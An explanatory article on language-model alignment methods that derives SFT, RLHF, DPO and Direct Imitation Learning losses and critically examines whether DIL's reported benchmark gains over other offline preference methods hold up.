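# Benchmark comparisons of imitation-based alignment and RLHF: how to judge whether the reported gains hold up

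## What is being compared: imitation, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast collection of text. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Alignment, in the narrow sense used in machine learning, is further training that makes the model more likely to give responses people want. In imitation, developers train the model to produce responses similar to good examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two responses is better, a second model learns from those judgements to give responses a numerical score, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same judgements but skips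 both the scoring model and the reinforcement learning.

Researchers usually support a new method with a table of benchmark results. In some of these tables, a method with "imitation" in its name beats the RLHF family. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, Direct Imitation Learning (DIL). Interpreting these tables takes some background, because authors use both "imitation" and "RLHF" for several different things.

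### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest form of imitation. Developers collect demonstrations, meaning prompts paired with good responses, and train the model to make those responses more probable. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$ when it receives $x$. Training drives down this loss, an average over the demonstration set $\mathcal{D}$:

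$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

A demonstrated response that the model would give half the time contributes 0.69 to the average, and one that it would give one time in a hundred contributes 4.6. (Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Outside language modelling, this procedure is called behaviour cloning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 trained to mimic a human driver. They also describe the method's classic weakness. The learner trains only on situations that the expert got into, but in use it meets the results of its own mistakes, which the demonstrations may not cover, so one error makes the next more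 likely. In the standard worst-case analysis, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps, but it grows only in proportion to the steps if the learner can practise and have an expert correct it. How far this applies to language models is unsettled. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point to newer results in which long sequences do no extra harm, but only if training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

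There is a second description of SFT, and the dispute over imitation turns on it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and the order of the two matters. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's distribution of responses and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's, because the two quantities differ only by a term that does not involve $\theta$. This is called the forward KL, and the version with the model first, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_E)$, is called the reverse KL.

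The SFT loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives SFT from a broader imitation objective that does include such a term, and finds that the term becomes a constant during the derivation and so stops affecting the updates.

### RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that became standard. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

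The process starts with SFT, in this case on about 13,000 prompts for which hired labellers had written demonstrations.

Next comes the reward model. For each of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model $r_\phi$ gives each response a number. An old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the choices: the probability that a person prefers one response is $\sigma(\text{the difference in reward})$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73 percent preference, and a gap of 3 means 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means minimising

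$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

A reward model fits people's preferences only roughly, because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72 percent of the choices made by the labellers who had supplied their training data, and 70 percent of those made by other labellers.

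In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise the scores. The objective has a brake built in:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, PPO can find odd responses that score well without being good. The penalty also keeps the model from converging on a single high-scoring answer.

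### How DPO removes the reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the same objective. For any reward $r$ its exact solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, so the formula is useless as a recipe. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

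$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward $Z(x)$ is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains for each response is $\beta$ times a log-ratio: the logarithm of the model's probability for that response divided by the reference model's. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

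$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

This method minimises an ordinary loss on a fixed dataset of pairs. It uses no separate reward model, and the language model generates no text during training.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the response that people preferred. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap is $\log 4$. If training instead halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth, the gap is still $\log 4$ and the loss is the same. Much of the case for imitation-based alternatives is based on this problem.

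DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if the Bradley–Terry model holds and training reaches the optimum. In practice, DPO is an offline method that learns from a fixed set of responses, while PPO is online and learns from responses the model samples during training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that DPO's tie to the reference model holds at the optimum but does not restrain the model on the way there. They also cite a theorem that offline methods need much wider data. The pairs must cover the responses any candidate model might give, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of those the best model would give. If no pair contains a very good response, DPO has nothing to lead it to one, but PPO might still sample one.

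### Forward and reverse KL on three answers

Take a prompt with two good answers, A and B, and one bad answer, C. An expert gives A and B equally often and slips into C one time in a hundred. Suppose that the model being trained is too limited to match the expert exactly and has to end up as one of the two models in the lower rows. (The figures are invented, and the logarithms are natural.)

| | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
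|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Broad model | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad model, even though that model gives bad answers. It weights each answer by how often the expert gives it, so almost never giving B adds 1.93 from that term alone. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, states formally that this penalty goes to infinity as the model's probability for an answer that the target gives falls to zero. Reverse KL weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so dropping B adds little, while giving C 30 percent of the time adds 1.02. The literature calls the forward behaviour mode covering (or mass covering) and the reverse behaviour mode seeking.

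On a benchmark that draws one answer per prompt, the narrow model would score 99 percent and the broad model 70, even though the narrow model almost never produces B. So a method that leans towards reverse KL can win on such a test partly by giving up variety, which the test does not measure.

RLHF minimises a reverse KL divergence. Substituting the formula for the reward into the RLHF objective gives, up to a constant, $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the reference model reweighted by a learned reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes SFT as minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) reaches a similar interpretation as a limiting case, starting from a different assumption about preferences. DIL also minimises a reverse KL, but its stated target is the distribution of the chosen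 responses rather than $\pi^*$.

If the model could match the expert exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them would not matter. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that an exact match would take complete data and unlimited computation. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), collapse comes from a small $\beta$ combined with a model family that cannot reach the target, not from reverse KL alone. Reinforcement learning also forgets less than SFT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, even though one would expect mode-covering SFT to preserve more of what the model already knew. That matters for any test of older skills such as arithmetic.

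Zeng and colleagues use "forward" for the penalty that most authors call "reverse", so the order of the two distributions in the formula is a safer guide than the label.

### What "imitation" can mean

In its oldest sense, imitation means learning from demonstrations. Somebody has written or selected a response because it is good, and the model learns to produce responses like it. Both SFT and SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) do this. SPIN trains the model to favour the demonstrations over its own earlier attempts, using a loss closely resembling DPO's.

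DIL imitates the chosen responses in preference pairs. "Chosen" only means that a labeller liked a response better than the other one in the pair. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses come from the SFT model, and they can both be poor. A perfect imitator of the chosen responses would be as good as those responses and no better. DPO can also involve imitation. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make DPO's reference model by training on the chosen responses alone, which is plain imitation.

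Imitation can also mean copying a stronger model. Zeng and colleagues mention in passing that the "expert" behind a demonstration set is sometimes a large, well-aligned model such as GPT-4. If a small model improves after training on GPT-4's answers, the gain may come from its teacher, and a different loss on the same answers might have worked as well. A stronger model can also supply preference pairs, so who wrote the responses matters for preference-based methods too.

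Some theorists reject the distinction between imitation and RLHF. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF is itself imitation of the chosen responses. Wang and colleagues argue that SFT learns an implicit reward, as DPO does. Sun and van der Schaar class both RLHF and DPO as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's behaviour. On any of these views, a table of imitation against RLHF compares particular losses on particular data, and a higher score for one method is weak evidence about imitation in general.

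### What an "RLHF baseline" can mean

A baseline is the method that a new one has to beat. Strictly, an RLHF baseline is PPO with a learned reward model, as in InstructGPT. It takes a lot of compute because, besides the model in training, it needs the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how well an unfinished response will score. Even this version has variants. Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original pre-training objective into PPO to recover performance lost on standard language tests, and they use the name InstructGPT for the models trained with that mixture.

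Other online methods still sample from the model but use fewer components. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, has no critic. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to the same prompt and credits each with its reward minus the average of the others. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last gets a credit of 4. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also compares responses within the group, but divides the differences by the spread of the scores. DPO becomes an online method, called iterative DPO, if developers alternate between sampling new pairs from the current model and training on them.

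Offline methods do none of this. Raheja and Pochhi classify DPO as offline, along with IPO, KTO and SimPO, which change the form of the loss, the type of label or the use of the reference model. Authors often treat these methods as substitutes for RLHF because they descend from its objective, and they need much less compute. But a results table that compares a new method only with offline methods, as the DIL paper's does, includes no reinforcement learning.

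### The order of the checks

Doing the checks in a fixed order saves work, because error bars are of little use if the comparison is between the wrong two methods.

1. Start with the claim. Which method beat which others, on which tests, and by how much? "Outperforms existing methods" may mean every column of the table or most of them.
2. Look at the tests. A set of school mathematics problems with an answer key measures something real, but it is not what people meant when they marked one response as better than another.
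3. If a language model acted as judge, find out which one, and what it compared the responses with.
4. Go through the baselines and sort them into PPO, other online methods and offline methods. Check as well that they learned from the same responses as the new method.
5. Compare the training recipes. Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate of the SFT stage that precedes DPO, and the win rate of the final model rose from 15.6 to 21.5 percent. Many new methods are announced on smaller gains than that.
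6. Only then ask about chance: how many questions the test has, and whether the authors repeated their training runs with different random seeds.

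## The claim to be checked: Direct Imitation Learning and its published results

Xiao and colleagues introduced Direct Imitation Learning (DIL) in a paper presented in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They argue that RLHF already imitates the chosen responses, and that a method designed to do this directly should get better results. In the abstract, they report that DIL "outperforms existing methods on various challenging benchmarks".

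The theory could be right even if the gains have another cause. To find out, a reader has to follow the derivation far enough to see which steps are exact and which are approximations.

### Reward learning as imitation of the chosen responses

Take all the responses that labellers would choose for a prompt and call their distribution $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. Now build a model of that distribution from the reference model and a reward:

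$$p_\phi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\phi(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big)$$

This has the same form as the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with $\beta$ set to 1. To fit it, adjust the reward until the chosen responses become as probable as possible, which means minimising the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}\,\|\,p_\phi)$. Leaving out a term that does not involve $\phi$, each chosen response contributes

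$$-\,r_\phi(x,y_w)+\log Z_\phi(x),\qquad Z_\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

$Z_\phi$ is an average over everything the reference model might write, and nobody can compute it. But a preference pair supplies two responses, and the average of $\exp r_\phi$ over those two can serve as an estimate. With that estimate the expression becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)-\log 2$$

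which is the ordinary reward-model loss from RLHF minus a constant. So fitting a reward model to preferences can count as imitating the chosen responses, as long as one accepts a two-sample estimate of $Z_\phi$.

Two samples can give a poor estimate of the average. Suppose $\exp r_\phi$ is 1 for 99 percent of the reference model's responses and 101 for the rest. The true average is 2, but in 98 percent of pairs both responses have a value of 1, so the estimate is 1.

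On this account, RLHF imitates the chosen responses in two stages. It first fits the reward by minimising a forward KL, and PPO then fits the language model by minimising a reverse KL. The two stages have the same target only when $\beta$ is 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes the final target sharper than the distribution of chosen responses, because the reward is divided by $\beta$ before it is exponentiated.

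### From reverse KL to a density ratio

DIL merges the two stages. Its starting point is the reverse KL divergence from the model to the chosen responses, and a little algebra splits this into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{chosen}})=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

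Minimising this is equivalent to solving the RLHF problem with $\beta=1$ and $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. The density ratio $\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, written $\rho^*$, is how many times more common a response is among the chosen responses than in the reference model's output.

Statisticians have estimated density ratios for decades without first estimating the two distributions. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes the usual set-up, in which a model of the ratio is fitted to independent samples from both distributions. It also describes a 2012 result by Sugiyama and colleagues, which shows that the classical techniques minimise a Bregman divergence. A Bregman divergence measures the error of a straight-line approximation to a convex function $h$, and each choice of $h$ gives a different loss.

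DIL does not train a separate ratio model. The reverse KL is zero when $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, and at that point $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $\rho^*$. So the language model can itself represent the ratio, much as it represents the reward in DPO. Write

$$\rho_\theta(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and fit $\rho_\theta$ to $\rho^*$. Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) does this by minimising the average squared error under the reference model:

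$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(\rho_\theta-\rho^*)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\rho_\theta^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}\big[\rho_\theta\big]+\text{constant}$$

The unknown $\rho^*$ has disappeared from the part that matters, because averaging $\rho^*\rho_\theta$ over reference responses is the same as averaging $\rho_\theta$ over chosen ones. What remains needs samples from $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, which the dataset has, and samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which it may not have. Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses for the latter, and arrive at the DIL loss:

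$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[-\rho_\theta(y_w)+\tfrac12\,\rho_\theta(y_l)^2\right]$$

This loss no longer contains a reverse KL divergence, which matters when the model is too limited to match its target. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, reverse KL favoured the narrow model over the broad one. With a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, the LSIF error is 0.19 for the broad model and 0.71 for the narrow one, so LSIF favours the broad model. If the reference model instead gives C only 5 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the errors are 0.89 for the broad model and 0.50 for the narrow one, so LSIF favours the narrow model. (These figures are illustrative arithmetic, not results from the paper.) The loss that DIL trains on therefore doesn't guarantee the mode-seeking behaviour that motivates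 reverse KL.

### The UKL and BCE variants, and DPO as a special case

Other choices of $h$ produce other members of the family. UKL comes from an unnormalised form of the KL divergence, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) from training a classifier to tell the two kinds of response apart. For a single pair the losses are:

| Loss | Contribution of one pair | Pull on the chosen response | Push on the rejected response |
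|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | $-\rho_w+\tfrac12\rho_l^2$ | $\rho_w$ | $\rho_l^2$ |
| UKL | $-\log\rho_w+\rho_l$ | $1$ | $\rho_l$ |
| BCE | $\log(1+1/\rho_w)+\log(1+\rho_l)$ | $\dfrac{1}{1+\rho_w}$ | $\dfrac{\rho_l}{1+\rho_l}$ |
| DPO with $\beta=1$ | $-\log\dfrac{\rho_w}{\rho_w+\rho_l}$ | $\dfrac{\rho_l}{\rho_w+\rho_l}$ | $\dfrac{\rho_l}{\rho_w+\rho_l}$ |

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the values of $\rho_\theta$ for the chosen and the rejected response. The last two columns, obtained by differentiating the loss, give how strongly a training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

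In this scheme, DPO estimates the density ratio contrastively. Its loss, shown in the bottom row, is the logarithmic loss for telling a chosen response from a stand-in for a reference sample. This pairwise loss depends only on $\rho_w/\rho_l$, so it can determine the density ratio only up to a factor. The LSIF, UKL and BCE losses are pointwise, meaning they treat $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ separately, so they also determine the ratio's scale.

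The first term of the UKL loss, $-\log\rho_w$, is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus a constant. The whole loss therefore amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on chosen responses with a penalty on rejected ones, so the method is more conventional than its derivation suggests.

DPO can also be linked to density ratios without reference samples. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) does this using the odds that labellers prefer one response to the other. Swapping the labels on a pair turns a sample of "first beats second" into a sample of "second beats first", so the same data serve for both halves of the ratio. Kim and colleagues show that DPO is the logistic regression case of their framework, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), and prove that every valid $h$ leads to the same best model if the model has enough capacity.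 The choice of $h$ changes how much each pair counts during training. A gain from switching losses within this family therefore comes from reweighting examples and doesn't support one theory of alignment over another.

They also give a formula that shows how far DPO's target can be from the distribution of chosen responses. At the optimum, the model's odds between two responses equal the labellers' odds, raised to the power $1/\beta$, times the reference model's odds. DPO is therefore a special case of imitating the chosen distribution only when $\beta=1$. Practitioners often set $\beta$ to 0.1, which raises the labellers' odds to the tenth power.

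### Rejected responses in place of reference samples

Rejected responses are a biased sample of what the reference model writes, because someone has removed the better response from each pair. A small example shows the effect. Let a prompt have three possible responses, with the chosen, rejected and reference distributions in the top half of this table. The bottom half gives the model that minimises each loss, among models whose probabilities sum to one. (This is a calculation on invented numbers, and not part of the paper. Rounding makes some rows sum to slightly more or less than 1.)

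| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses (the target) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rejected responses | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| LSIF with true reference samples | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LSIF with rejected responses | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| UKL with rejected responses | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| BCE with rejected responses | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| DPO with $\beta=1$, independent pairs | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

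LSIF recovers the chosen distribution exactly when it is given true reference samples. When rejected responses are used instead, it gives A 90 percent of the probability, although labellers chose A 70 percent of the time. This happens because the squared term in the loss penalises a response in proportion to how often it appears in those samples, and A makes up 30 percent of the rejected responses but 50 percent of the true reference samples. All the variants overshoot, LSIF the most. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

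So, at least in this example, DIL as trained exaggerates whatever separates chosen from rejected responses instead of imitating the chosen ones. That may well be useful. If A is the best answer, a model that gives it 90 percent of the time will beat a faithful imitator on any test that draws one answer per prompt. But then part of the gain comes from the approximation and should not be credited to the principle of imitation.

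At a practical $\beta$, DPO exaggerates far more. With $\beta=0.1$, its exact optimum in the same example gives odds of about eight million to one for A over B, while the chosen responses have odds of 3.5 to one. Real training on finite data may stop well short of that optimum. Still, DIL's target lies between DPO's and true imitation, so comparing DIL with DPO changes both the sharpness of the target and the form of the loss.

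Averaging the squared term over both responses in each pair, instead of taking it from the rejected one alone, would remove the bias if the reference model wrote both responses. A response picked at random from such a pair is a true reference sample, so the reference distribution is an even mixture of the chosen and rejected distributions. In the example, the average of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.5, and the same holds for B and C.

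Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, assume this kind of mixture, with preferred responses making up a fixed share $t$ of the reference distribution and unpreferred ones the remaining $1-t$. Their method, DDRO, estimates the ratio between unpreferred and preferred responses, then uses the mixture to convert it into the ratio between reference and preferred. In the example, A is 0.43 times as common among rejected responses as among chosen ones. Half of that plus one half is 0.71, and dividing the reference probability of 0.5 by 0.71 gives back 0.7. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that their estimator approaches the true preferred distribution as data accumulate, whatever preference model people follow. In training they also add an explicit KL penalty, because they expect the ratio loss alone to erase what the model had learned. They report that DDRO matches or beats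 KTO, and that it nearly matches or beats DPO even though it ignores which responses belong to the same pair. So a method with a sounder estimate of the ratio is competitive with the standard ones, but it does not consistently beat DPO.

The mixture also limits what faithful imitation could achieve. When both responses in a pair come from the reference model, a response can be at most twice as common among the chosen ones as in the model's own output, because it has only two chances to enter the pair. Perfectly imitating the chosen responses is then equivalent to sampling the reference model twice and keeping the better response. If the same consistent preferences decide every comparison and there are no ties, this would beat a single new response from the reference model two-thirds of the time. A method that wins clearly more often than that on such data is doing something besides imitation.

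In real datasets, the reference model often wrote neither response. The rejected responses are then not reference samples, and the even mixture fails too. The DPO paper's fallback is to use a reference model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. If that fine-tuning worked perfectly, the true density ratio would be 1 for every response and a correct imitation method would have nothing left to learn, but DIL's loss would still change the model. With the chosen distribution in the reference row of the example, the LSIF minimiser goes from the correct (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to about (0.92, 0.06, 0.02).

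### The experiments

Xiao and colleagues ran two groups of experiments. In one, they trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models with roughly seven and eight billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. This public dataset contains prompts, answers from various language models, and GPT-4's ratings of those answers. They then tested the trained models on six benchmarks with fixed answers, including MMLU-Pro, which has hard multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school arithmetic word problems.

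The other group of experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller research model, trained on two sets of human preferences. The TL;DR set contains Reddit posts with competing summaries. Anthropic-HH contains conversations with two possible replies, one of which a person chose as more helpful or less harmful. Here GPT-4 was the judge, so the scores are win rates and depend on which outputs GPT-4 tends to favor.

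The fixed-answer results divide by model. On Llama-3-8B, DIL has the best score on all six tests. On Mistral-7B it does not:

| Base model | Where DIL leads or trails |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ahead of every baseline on all six tests |
| Mistral-7B | behind plain SFT on MMLU-Pro; behind KTO, SLiC and CPO on GSM8K |

The claim that DIL "outperforms existing methods" is thus accurate for one of the two models and too strong for the other. The Mistral result on MMLU-Pro is the more awkward one for a preference method, because training started from the SFT model and the extra stage of preference training left the score slightly lower, or at best no higher. On GSM8K, three older methods that aren't motivated by density ratios or reverse KL do better than DIL.

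The comparison leaves out PPO, so the results only show how DIL performs against other offline methods. The scores on fixed-answer questions come from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, while the win rates come from Pythia, so the two tables don't show whether a single DIL model retains its arithmetic ability and also writes answers that a judge prefers.

That gap matters because a high score on GSM8K doesn't reliably predict a high score on tests where a judge compares answers. Kim and colleagues list AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. Most of the baseline figures come from the earlier SimPO paper. After a correction for answer length, SFT scored 26.0 percent, SLiC 33.9, KTO and CPO 34.1 each, and DPO 48.2. SLiC, KTO and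 CPO, which beat DIL on GSM8K with Mistral, were therefore about 14 points behind DPO here, though on a related model and a modified version of the UltraFeedback data.

### The likelihood explanation

Xiao and colleagues attribute DIL's results to a smaller drop in the likelihood of the chosen responses during training. DPO's loss allows that likelihood to drop, which could hurt performance in mathematics, where the chosen and rejected solutions to a problem may share most of their steps. Training that sharply lowers the likelihood of the rejected solution also lowers the likelihood of the steps it shares with the correct one.

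The gradients in the table of losses make the explanation plausible. Suppose training has halved the probability of a chosen response and cut that of the rejected one to a tenth, so that $\rho_w=0.5$ and $\rho_l=0.1$. The next step then acts on the two log-probabilities with these strengths:

| Loss | Pull on the chosen response | Push on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| LSIF | 0.50 | 0.01 |
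| UKL | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| BCE | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| DPO with $\beta=1$ | 0.17 | 0.17 |

DPO still pushes the probability of the rejected response down as hard as it pushes the probability of the chosen one up. LSIF has nearly stopped pushing the rejected response down and pushes the chosen one up fifty times harder, so it does less damage to all responses similar to the rejected one.

LSIF has a weakness in the same place, though, because its pull on a chosen response is proportional to $\rho_w$ and so shrinks as the response's probability falls. At a hundredth of the original probability, the pull is 0.01, compared with 1 under UKL. The pull also grows without limit as the probability rises. Raising the probability of every token in a 300-token response by 2 percent multiplies the response's probability, and therefore the LSIF pull on it, by about 380. A few long responses could dominate a training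 step, which is one reason the treatment of length matters so much in comparisons of this kind.

SLiC and CPO offer a check on the explanation, because they preserve GSM8K scores on both Mistral and Llama. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) asks for a fixed margin between the log-probabilities of the two responses. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) uses a logistic loss like DPO's but without the reference model. Both add a further term:

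$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}}=\max\!\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The final term in each is the SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight $\lambda$. It directly raises the log-probability of that response, with the same strength however far the probability has dropped. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), the other method that scores higher than DIL on GSM8K with Mistral, has no such term, but it scores chosen and rejected responses separately against a common reference level, so it also raises the chosen response's probability independently of the rejected one.

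This pattern supports the idea that keeping the chosen responses likely preserves arithmetic performance. It gives much less support to DIL in particular, since adding an SFT term to an ordinary preference loss seems to work as well, and better on Mistral. That term is itself plain imitation, and the GSM8K results don't show that the density ratio is needed.

The results also don't establish that likelihood is the cause, because the losses differ in several ways. DIL keeps the reference model, which SLiC and CPO drop, and their targets differ in sharpness. A direct test would be to add the same SFT term to DPO, tune its weight, and check whether DIL still does better on GSM8K. It would be equally informative to train with the squared term averaged over both responses, because this would separate true imitation from the exaggeration that comes with using rejected responses alone.

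### Reviews, replications and the nearest outside evidence

ICLR accepted the paper by Xiao and colleagues after peer review, but the proceedings page does not include the reviews, and reviewers do not normally rerun experiments. No independent replication of the DIL results has been found. Penn State's research portal lists five Scopus citations for the paper, which suggests that few groups have built on it.

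The benchmark site Wizwand lists eight scores under the paper by Xiao and colleagues, including 92.5 percent on GSM8K, 76 percent on MMLU and three win rates on tests of personalisation. Most of these tests do not appear in the paper, and the listing does not name the studies that produced the scores. They may come from later work that used DIL as a baseline. Readers cannot use them to confirm anything about the original comparison without the base model and the competing scores from the same runs.

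The closest outside evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with several losses. Every run started from the same SFT model and used the same $\beta$, learning rate and batch size. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the dataset's preferred responses and with the SFT model's outputs. Higher entropy means more variety.

| Loss | Win rate against preferred responses | Win rate against SFT | Entropy |
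|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.5 | – | 3.508 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.801 |
| Reverse KL to DPO's target | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.321 |
| KLIEP, the pairwise relative of UKL | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.901 |
| LSIF, pairwise | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.908 |
| SBA | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.010 |

This comparison tests whether a least-squares loss is better than a logistic one, but it doesn't test DIL. The LSIF loss here applies to the gap between the two responses in a pair and leaves the level of each response free, so it lacks the feature that the likelihood explanation relies on. The least-squares loss raises the win rate by two points against the preferred responses and by one point against SFT. Every win rate in the table is a multiple of half a point, which would be consistent with 200 comparisons. If so, a two-point gain is a difference of four comparisons.

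The reverse KL row is relevant to DIL's motivation. Kim and colleagues took that loss from earlier work, in a simplified form that uses only the responses in each pair. Its win rates are about the same as DPO's but its entropy is 17 percent lower, so training narrowed the model's output for no clear gain in quality. LSIF produced slightly more variety than DPO. Reverse KL and LSIF behaved differently, as one would expect from the mathematics above, so a result for one should not count as evidence for the other.

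Only SBA, the loss that Kim and colleagues propose, has a large lead. It is a rescaled version of another loss in their table, Basu's power divergence, which reached 51.0 percent against the preferred responses. The rescaling is meant to reduce the gradients to the size of DPO's. By their formulas, the pairwise LSIF loss begins training with gradients eight times as large as DPO's, so using the same learning rate for both did not treat them equally.

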